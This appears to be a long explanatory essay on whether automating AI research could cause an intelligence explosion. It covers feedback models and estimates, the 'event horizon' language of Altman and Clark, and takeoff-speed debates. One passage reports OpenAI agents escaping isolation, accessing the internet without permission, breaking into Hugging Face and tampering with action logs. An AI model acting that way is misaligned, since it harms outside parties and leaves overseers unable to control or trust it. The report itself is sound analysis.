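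Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. When that pattern continues, each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months in the model. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first.

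The general rule takes three steps. Let S be software efficiency and R the cumulative research effort.

1. By the definition of r, S grows in proportion to R^r. For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.
2. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

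For r = 0.8 this is 2^0.25, or 1.19, and for r = 1.2 it is 2^(−1/6), or 0.89. If the first doubling takes a month, the results are as follows.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.19 months | 1 month | 0.89 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.0 months | 1 month | 0.63 months |
| Tenth doubling | 4.8 months | 1 month | 0.35 months |
| Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | 25 months | 10 months | 6 months |

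The derivation assumes that no step of the research needs a human, that experiments never wait for computers, that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, and that r stays constant. Critics have disputed all four.

Both k and r have a threshold at 1, but they measure different things. A chain reaction with k fixed above 1 grows exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time. AI research already grows exponentially at r = 1. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is the hyperbolic growth of the doomsday paper. (In that paper's notation, e = 1 − 1/r.) The difference is more important below the threshold, where a chain reaction stops but AI research in this model does not. At r = 0.8, efficiency in the long run rises as the fourth power of elapsed time.

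Forethought calls the slowing case a "fizzle", which makes it sound harmless. In its example, with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. The report compares this, very roughly, with the total yearly improvement in the best AI systems of 2025, including better hardware. The gain would come without new chips, at a point when AI could already do all AI research. Inferring safety from r < 1 therefore takes the physics metaphor too far.

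Automating AI research would also start with a jump in the number of researchers, and a chain reaction has nothing like it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day, and an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while today's leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present ones. In 2025, Forethought guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two, even before the improved AI sped up research further. That figure is cautious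 for so large a workforce, and it doesn't depend on the value of r.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from years when people did the work, by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of people trying to increase it. Forethought collected several estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for solving a standard class of logic problem. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4.

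Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers by judgement. They first raised them to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out improvements made after a system's main training and don't fully count new abilities. They then lowered them to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical researchers got more computing power every year and researchers in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would not. The threshold is well inside this final range.

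In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill thought the debate could make little more progress with weak data and badly specified models and, as their title suggests, needed experiments.

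The data are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose idea turned out to be useful. Computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds errors in both directions. Some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. But much of the measured gain may come from a handful of innovations that work best at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If progress depended on such innovations, r would drop once the supply of computers stopped growing.

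Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates would mean, starting from a recent doubling time of four and a half months, with each doubling taking 76 percent as long as the last. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This result depends partly on the historical averages they use, which imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the immediate rate of progress by about 2.6. That is oddly high, since one would expect less than 2 because researchers duplicate one another's work, as they point out. If the multiplier is set to exactly 2 and r is kept at about 1.4, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last and the tenfold acceleration takes nearly two years. Progress still accelerates, but the timing depends on details that the data can't settle.

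### How much of the research AI already does

The figures on automation come mostly from AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so a second Anthropic figure is more informative. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely do research tasks that would take its staff days.

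GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. But the length of the tasks AI can handle has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extrapolating this trend, Chan and colleagues project that AI will be able to handle months-long research projects by mid-2028.

These percentages don't measure feedback, because a company could hand 90 percent of its work to AI even if better AI hardly sped up the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, try to measure how strong the feedback loop is now, while people are still part of it. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 166. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have recently grown at about the same rate,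 roughly tripling each year, so the next doubling of efficiency needs twice the effort. The loop can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points make research at least twice as productive, a gain of 15 percent per point. Since coding agents came out, the observed gain has been about 9 percent per point, which makes research about one and a half times as productive over 4.5 points.

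By this estimate, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. The calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity gains, which vary widely. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of about 4 times. The gain per point has been rising, so the researchers don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

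An estimate of 0.6 is compatible with an r above 1 because the two answer different questions. Forethought and Ho and Whitfill ask what would happen once AI did all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask what is happening while people still do much of it. Similarly, a half-built nuclear pile is subcritical, but its builders can't tell from that alone whether the finished pile will be subcritical.

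The disagreement looks larger than it is because the two papers define "explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the word only for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which they distinguish from self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less. Someone could accept everything in both papers and conclude that an explosion in the first sense won't happen but one in the second sense quite possibly will.

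### What could stop the loop

Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement rests partly on the observation that good ideas become harder to find. They do, but r already accounts for this. An r of 1.2 means that ideas are getting harder to find, but the workforce is growing fast enough to more than make up for it. To support the objection, a critic has to show that r is below 1 or soon would be.

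Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as with chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the unit. A fixed gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Choosing a measure is a real difficulty, though, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to combine lower cost and greater capability into a single measure of AI software quality. Thorstad's arguments about bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger, as is his demand for unusually good evidence for an unusually large claim. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion did not meet that standard, though the 2026 papers claim less than he did.

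Computing power is the bottleneck that researchers have studied most. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a million researchers sharing a fixed number of machines might spend most of their time waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a standard economic formula in which extra labour is a poor substitute for computers. If the number of computers is fixed, the pace of progress approaches a ceiling of about 32 times its starting level, however many researchers are added. Progress couldn't keep accelerating without limit under that ceiling, but a year's progress at the original pace could still happen in under two weeks.

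The data aren't enough to tell whether the real ceiling is near or far. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compares two models. In the baseline model, labour substitutes well for computing power, and the loop could accelerate. The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and there labour hardly substitutes at all. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power, which lends some support to the case for an explosion. But if ideas have to be tested at full scale, better algorithms don't help much, because they reduce the computing power each test needs but also make the full-scale runs more ambitious.

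Research might be hard to divide up even with plenty of computers. In a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of splitting up research, coordinating it and combining the results could hold back millions of AI workers. He considers this a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion. It bears on the assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much, which nobody has tested at anything like this scale.

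**Tasks that AI can't do** limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 95 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, research would go 20 times as fast. The remaining 5 percent would have to shrink for progress to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of the process than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that stall when the other parts hold up progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can only double in efficiency. However, a 2026 model by Davidson and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, allows an explosion despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. There is little evidence about which tasks will resist automation.

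The last of the main technical objections is that training takes time. A large training run can take three months or more, and researchers can't learn from a system that is still in training, however many of them there are. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train systems faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. Companies could also keep improving an existing system instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but don't know how much either would help.

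Even a successful loop might improve only some abilities. AI learns fastest on problems where a computer can check the answer, which include mathematics, programming and making algorithms more efficient, but not running clinical trials. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly becomes better at AI research but the acceleration is much smaller in the wider economy.

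### Where the comparison holds

AI research resembles a chain reaction in two ways: the products of one round drive the next, and a modest change in one number completely alters the long-run outcome. Good's argument didn't include the calculation needed to show this for AI, but that calculation supports the general pattern he and Turing described.

A chain reaction eventually runs out of fuel, and AI research would eventually run out of possible software improvements. At the physical limits of what software can get from a fixed set of computers, r would be zero, so it must fall below 1 before then. Forethought sees no good reason to assume, as people sometimes do, that this happens soon after AI reaches human level. Training the first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which leaves a lot of room for improvement,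 though nobody knows how much.

The explosion metaphor is least accurate in suggesting a moment of ignition. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes the term to imply that the process "will be triggered at a discrete point". She adds that this marks a point of no return if humanity loses control. Neither idea follows from the mathematics, and automation that goes from 1 to 26 percent in five months has no obvious moment of ignition. The same article reports that 53 percent of the machine-learning researchers in a 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 percent likely. The survey defined it as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast over less than five years, so a respondent could expect one without expecting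 a discrete trigger or a point of no return.

An explosion is also over in an instant, while the fast scenario of Chan and colleagues takes a year and a half to reach a tenfold acceleration. That is far slower than a bomb, though it would still give a legislature little time to respond.

Good thought an intelligence explosion could be welcome if the machine was docile, although the word "explosion" suggests destruction. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts medical advances and great material abundance along with new weapons. Much of the danger it describes comes from technology advancing faster than people can make decisions, which would be a serious problem even without physical destruction. If the century after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide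 how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

A reactor is a better comparison than a bomb, which leads people to believe that nobody could steer the process. People decide how many computers to give to automated research, when to start a training run and whether to use the result, and governments could put conditions on those decisions. Forethought imagines society keeping progress near the threshold by slowing AI research when it feels too fast and speeding it up when it feels too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed their rules during the COVID pandemic.

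However, the reactor comparison is too reassuring in two ways. Reactor operators have instruments that show whether the reaction is growing, while the best estimates of r range from 0.5 to 2, and AI companies hold much of the data needed to improve them. AI systems can also try to get around their controls, which uranium can't. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to be working on security tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face in search of private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

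## What does it mean to say that we have passed the event horizon?

Operators can shut down a reactor after the chain reaction has started, but nobody can do anything comparable from inside an event horizon. Saying that "we have passed the event horizon" with AI therefore sounds very fatalistic. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the phrase to open a reassuring essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture called *Inside the Event Horizon*, in which he presented an audience of economists and finance officials with a long list of things to do.

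### At the edge of a black hole

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. No signal from inside it can reach the outside, because light that starts inside ends up at the centre and nothing travels faster than light. For the Earth to have an event horizon, it would have to be squeezed inside a radius of just under a centimetre.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* describes a traveller who falls into a black hole while flashing a lamp at every tick of her watch. Observers at a safe distance receive the flashes further and further apart. They never see her cross the horizon, because she seems to freeze just above it while her light reddens and fades. The traveller sees her watch tick normally and notices no boundary, but no flash she sends after crossing can get out.

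She has to pick a large black hole for this. Gravity pulls harder on whichever end of her is nearer the black hole, which stretches her, and a physics text on LibreTexts points out that this may kill her before she reaches the horizon. It certainly would near a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun. She wouldn't feel the stretching at the edge of the black hole in the middle of our galaxy, which is some four million times as heavy as the Sun.

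Better instruments would not help her find the boundary, because whether a place is inside the horizon depends on whether light leaving it *ever* escapes, and that depends on everything that happens later. The horizon's position today depends on what falls into the black hole tomorrow. *Quasi-Local Black Hole Horizons* (Ashtekar and Krishnan, 2025) describes a shell of radiation collapsing on a region of empty space. The event horizon forms and grows in the empty region before the radiation arrives. *Black-to-White Hole Scenario* (2020) gives the example of an event horizon that may be forming "right now across this page", which the reader wouldn't find out for a very long time.

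Physicists simulating the merger of two black holes can locate the event horizon only after the simulation has ended. Over the past two decades they have therefore largely switched to "quasi-local" horizons. These depend only on the shape of space and time nearby, so physicists can track them as events unfold.

### Three claims about AI

People who carry the term over to AI may be making any of these claims:

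- Nobody can predict what happens after the crossing.
- Nobody can reverse it.
- Nobody may notice when it happens.

A change can be unpredictable, unnoticed or irreversible without being the other two. Voters may be unable to predict an election, but they all notice the result and can reverse it next time. Demolishing a cathedral is predictable and easy to notice, but nobody can undo it. A town's population may pass 10,000 without anyone noticing at the time, even though a statistician had predicted it and a few departures would reverse it. So if people have barely noticed AI's progress, that is not evidence that they have lost the power to stop it.

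The claim about prediction also fits the physics badly. People outside a black hole can't see in, but a traveller who has crossed the horizon still receives light from outside. In one respect her future is also more certain than anyone's, because according to general relativity she will reach the centre whatever she does. Vinge's version of the metaphor, in which people today look towards a future they can't see into, at least places the observer outside the horizon. Saying that we have already crossed places us inside, where we could see more but could no longer leave.

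In physics, saying that we have passed the event horizon would require knowledge of the entire future. Passing the point of no return means that nothing anyone does from now on will bring us back, so someone who thinks the future is unpredictable has little basis for claiming that we have passed it.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

These confusions are old. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

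| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
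| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows rapidly | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can make that forecast, while the explosion school considers it far too slow, because progress would by then run at the speed of machines. The two schools also conflict with each other, since the explosion school's claim that "superintelligence will follow rapidly" is itself a prediction about what smarter minds will do.

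The strong event-horizon claim is the least convincing of the three. Its supporting example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person would indeed have had to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move, but even a beginner watching a friend play against it could have predicted with great confidence that Deep Blue would win.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

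Altman used the words "event horizon" once, without defining them, in his first sentence: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He went on to argue that people may not notice. Robots don't walk the streets, people still die of disease, and the approach of superintelligence is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He wrote that wonders become routine and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

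His evidence was that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, that AI agents had begun to do real cognitive work, and that some scientists reported being two or three times as productive. He also described feedback loops in which AI was helping researchers build better AI, revenue was paying for more data centres, and robots might soon build other robots. This evidence supports the claim that progress was accelerating, but it does not show a point of no return, because nothing he listed would have prevented governments from agreeing to ban large training runs the following week.

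Altman's view of prediction was nearly the opposite of Vinge's. He granted that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he expected AI systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. He described progress as "one smooth curve" and wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit". The 2026 forecast was right, as AI's work on long-standing mathematical problems that year showed. The essay starts with the event-horizon school's image, but it also relies on the explosion school's feedback loops and draws the accelerating-change school's curve, which is roughly the mixture Yudkowsky meant by "paste".

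Altman made requests that make sense only if people are still in charge. He wanted the alignment problem solved first, which means reliably getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. Then he wanted superintelligence made cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He also wanted society to start discussing the limits within which people may use it.

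Altman had been closer to the physics five months earlier. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* quotes his six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side", and his explanation that it might refer to the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment happens. By June he had decided which side, but the essay doesn't explain what settled the question.

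Readers interpreted the sentence in different ways. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, called the claim "hotly debated" on social media, and said new research might support it. McKay's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* emphasized that the change was arriving "almost imperceptibly". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views but objected that the essay was trying to convince people everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reported that the essay had nearly 600,000 readers and described its thesis as "all upside". The critics mostly attacked the essay as too reassuring, even though it opened by declaring a point of no return.

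OpenAI repeated the point about unnoticed change that November in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), recalling how the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on. The milestone did pass quietly, but it is a poor example of an event horizon because anyone can check whether a machine passes for human in conversation.

By July 2026 Altman had replaced the event horizon with the singularity, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Elon Musk agreed with Altman. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agents were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Those facts are the right kind of evidence for judging a claim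 about irreversibility, though they come from only one incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez also warned that if the singularity looks like normal life, people could treat each new ability as another sign that it has arrived.

A sceptical report in Tom's Hardware proposed testing instead whether capability per unit of computing power was rising steeply, as it should in an intelligence explosion. It also recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in May that the world was in the "foothills" of the singularity. That metaphor puts the singularity ahead of us, whereas the head of another leading laboratory had described it as already around us within the same three months. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) concluded that the builders of the most advanced AI increasingly believed the event horizon was "already behind us".

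### Clark's lecture in Bangkok

Clark gave the lecture on 17 October 2026 at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He published the text in his newsletter two days later as *Import AI 477* (2026). The event horizon appears only in the lecture's title. In the body he talked about the singularity, which he described as AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep up. He thought 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun.

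That is a claim about speed, and none of the three event-horizon claims depends on it. The closest match is again the unnoticed crossing, since Clark told his audience that AI would bring more change than they expected. He also suggested some unpredictability by quoting Vinge's line about discarding our models. He did not claim irreversibility. He saw losing control of the technology as something that could still happen, and he wanted the world to "pace or otherwise control its development".

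Most of his evidence came from measurements, which a traveller could not use to detect a real event horizon. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects, had risen from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 2 percent to 94 percent. On TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems written by physicists, GPT-6 Astra ended with 49 correct after it disputed some of the official answers and the experts found errors in their own calculations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) added that the 94 percent excludes a separate tier of 43 problems, and that an IMF staff note ties the economic gains to how widely people adopt AI. The scores are strong evidence of fast progress in science, but they don't show whether anyone can still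 slow it down.

Clark asked governments to build up electricity supply, data centres, laboratories and robots, because the world's 10 million scientists might soon direct a billion virtual scientists. He wanted faster drug testing so that discoveries would not pile up untested. He also asked for strict human oversight of AI in biology, rules for AI companies, and restraint. In an interview in Bangkok with Bhatt, the editor of the IMF's magazine, he said that companies should have to disclose their safety and security practices.

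Clark had used a different image the day before. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reported that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared AI to a Formula 1 car that needed barriers to protect bystanders. Clark replied that it was worse, "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes", but thought the world could "get our arms around it" if people took it seriously. The image of a car without brakes is alarming, but it suits his requests far better than a black hole does because it implies a remedy, which is to install brakes.

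The coverage made little use of the event horizon metaphor. EconoTimes quoted "The singularity is here" but didn't mention the lecture's title. In China, 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile of Clark as the arts graduate who bet correctly on the singularity, opened with the same quote and the billion virtual scientists. In Thailand, PostToday's *AI กำหนดอนาคตมนุษย์ ใครลงทุนดาต้า เซ็นเตอร์ ก่อน ได้เปรียบ* (2026) reported that the politician Korn Chatikavanij agreed with Clark, under a headline about the advantage of investing in data centres first. Clark, however, told Bhatt that if he were finance minister of a low-income country, he wouldn't spend on expensive power plants or data centres.

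### Forecasts from beyond the horizon

Altman and Clark both still make many predictions, although the event horizon metaphor suggests that what lies beyond is hard to foresee. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, Altman said in February 2026 that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He also called for a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the newsletter issue before his lecture, Clark moved his expected date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, partly because a new test showed AI systems getting better at designing experiments.

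This is defensible. Like the beginner watching Deep Blue, Clark can predict that science will speed up without knowing what AI will discover. People can also plan under this kind of uncertainty, as they do when they prepare for earthquakes without knowing when they will happen. The uncertainty even makes some plans more attractive, such as publishing safety practices and measuring changes in the labour market, because they are useful across a wide range of futures.

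The defence doesn't cover everything in the lecture. Clark cited modelling in which the American economy reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI becomes capable and spreads quickly, and he used "economic doctrine" to infer that new industries would have to appear. If Vinge was right that our models must be discarded, that modelling must be discarded too. The figure is also modest for a singularity. Reaching it from about $30 trillion in 2025 requires growth of nearly 8 percent a year, and China's economy grew faster than that for three decades. Building laboratories for a billion virtual scientists is a bet on a fairly specific future, in which AI still needs physical experiments and people still direct them. It may well be a good bet, but only for someone who rejects the strong event-horizon claim.

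Irreversibility is harder to reconcile with the advice. Passing a point of no return doesn't always make action pointless, since a skydiver who can't return to the aircraft still has every reason to open the parachute. Inside a black hole, action is pointless because every path leads to the centre. Altman and Clark both ask people to influence where AI goes, so they reject the implication of the metaphor that matters most for policy, which is that nothing people do can change the outcome.

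A speaker who means that something has become irreversible can name the option that is gone. For example, nobody can recall the weights of an AI model, the numbers that encode what it has learned, once thousands of people have downloaded them. But companies can still decline to start a training run, and OpenAI could still switch off the agents that broke into Hugging Face. People can check each of these claims without knowing the entire future of the universe, which makes them closer to the quasi-local horizons that physicists now prefer.

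## Has the word takeoff clarified or confused the experts' disagreement?

Experts had been arguing about takeoffs for at least 17 years when Altman announced that "the takeoff has started". They wanted to know how long a takeoff would last, when it would begin, and whether one company would get far ahead of the others, but they have tended to answer all three questions with the words "fast" and "slow".

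### From the runway to the economy

An airliner takes off in about a minute, but the economist W. W. Rostow used the word for a much longer process. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), take-off is the third of five stages in a country's development, when a few leading industries grow quickly, investment rises sharply, and growth becomes the economy's normal condition. Rostow dated Britain's take-off from 1783 to 1802 and thought a country needed at least another half-century to reach maturity. Critics replied that some countries make a false start and slip back.

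Singularity writers may have been thinking of Rostow or only of aircraft. They share his idea that growth becomes self-sustaining, but mostly leave out the possibility of slipping back. They also divide takeoffs into "hard" and "soft", adjectives that usually describe landings. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, equate a hard takeoff with "foom", a comic-book sound effect that became a technical term.

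### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* defines the question as whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly.

Hanson summarised his opponent's case in a post called *AI Go Foom*. People can change their own brains only by thinking new thoughts, while a machine could rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware. The smarter it got, the faster it would improve. A system that grows faster eventually overtakes the others, however far behind it starts, so a single computer might go from below human level to able to take over the world in a few days.

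Yudkowsky answered that his thesis was about a threshold. He argued that if an AI puts much of its effort into getting better at improving itself, the resulting curve is either flat or "FOOM", depending on how strongly the improvements feed back. The dispute over that feedback is factual, and researchers later tried to settle it by estimating r.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed over the word "singularity". Hanson used it for any sudden speed-up in growth, which put the human brain, farming, industry and future AI in one category. Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that to group them this way "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He wrote that one can predict hemlock will kill Socrates by noting that other people who drank it died, or by working out what it does to his nerves and muscles. He wanted the second kind of argument about AI. Hanson replied that everyone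 understands new things through old categories, and that thousands of economists had tested the ones he used.

The experts disagreed mainly about evidence, so a better definition of "takeoff" could not have settled the question. The history of economic growth is a good guide to AI if AI belongs with farming and industry, but may be nearly irrelevant otherwise.

According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano took over the argument for a gradual takeoff in 2018.

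### Four ways to time a takeoff

Calendar time is the obvious measure of a takeoff's speed. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI's future, quotes the ranges in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These ranges leave a gap between days and months, so a takeoff of three weeks has no category. Applying them also requires knowing when a takeoff starts and finishes, and AI Impacts notes that people are usually vague about both.

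Economic doubling times avoid that problem. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one means 100 percent. World output has recently grown around 3 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest global growth in history.

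The gap between AI projects matters most to people who worry about power. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the transition to superintelligence takes three months, the leader finishes before the rival starts, but if it takes three years, they go through most of it at the same time. An Econlib post siding with Hanson contrasts a gradual, decentralised arrival with a sudden "foom" that gives the first mover a dramatic advantage. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

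*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff as the time between two capability levels, from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. In the accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave a 25 percent chance that this would take less than a year and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than three. When he counted only the tasks involved in AI research, those chances fell to 10 and 30 percent. The estimates differ because he expected AI to automate its own research earlier than the rest of the economy, so that process would already be well under way when AI could automate 20 percent of all cognitive tasks.

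### A takeoff that is slow and fast at once

People can call the same forecast a slow takeoff or a fast one. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical AI that can do any work a person can and whose output triples every year. Suppose AI output starts at 1 percent of human output, and human output grows by 3 percent a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth that year | AI's share |
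|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | | 1% |
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 106 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 106 | 9 | 115 | 9% | 8% |
| 3 | 109 | 27 | 136 | 18% | 20% |
| 4 | 113 | 81 | 194 | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 116 | 243 | 359 | 85% | 68% |
| 6 | 119 | 729 | 848 | 136% | 86% |

Output first doubles within a single year in year 6. It had already more than tripled over the previous four years, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. It is moderate by Bostrom's ranges. It would surely feel fast to anyone living through it, because AI's share of output would rise from 8 percent to 86 percent in one four-year government term, from the end of year 2 to the end of year 6. The table doesn't show the gap between projects, since its figures fit a world with one AI company or fifty.

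The label is also very sensitive to how fast AI output is assumed to grow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the economy would double within one year before it had doubled over four years, and the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test. Yet AI would reach a 69 percent share only one year sooner than in the table.

### Which disputes were about facts?

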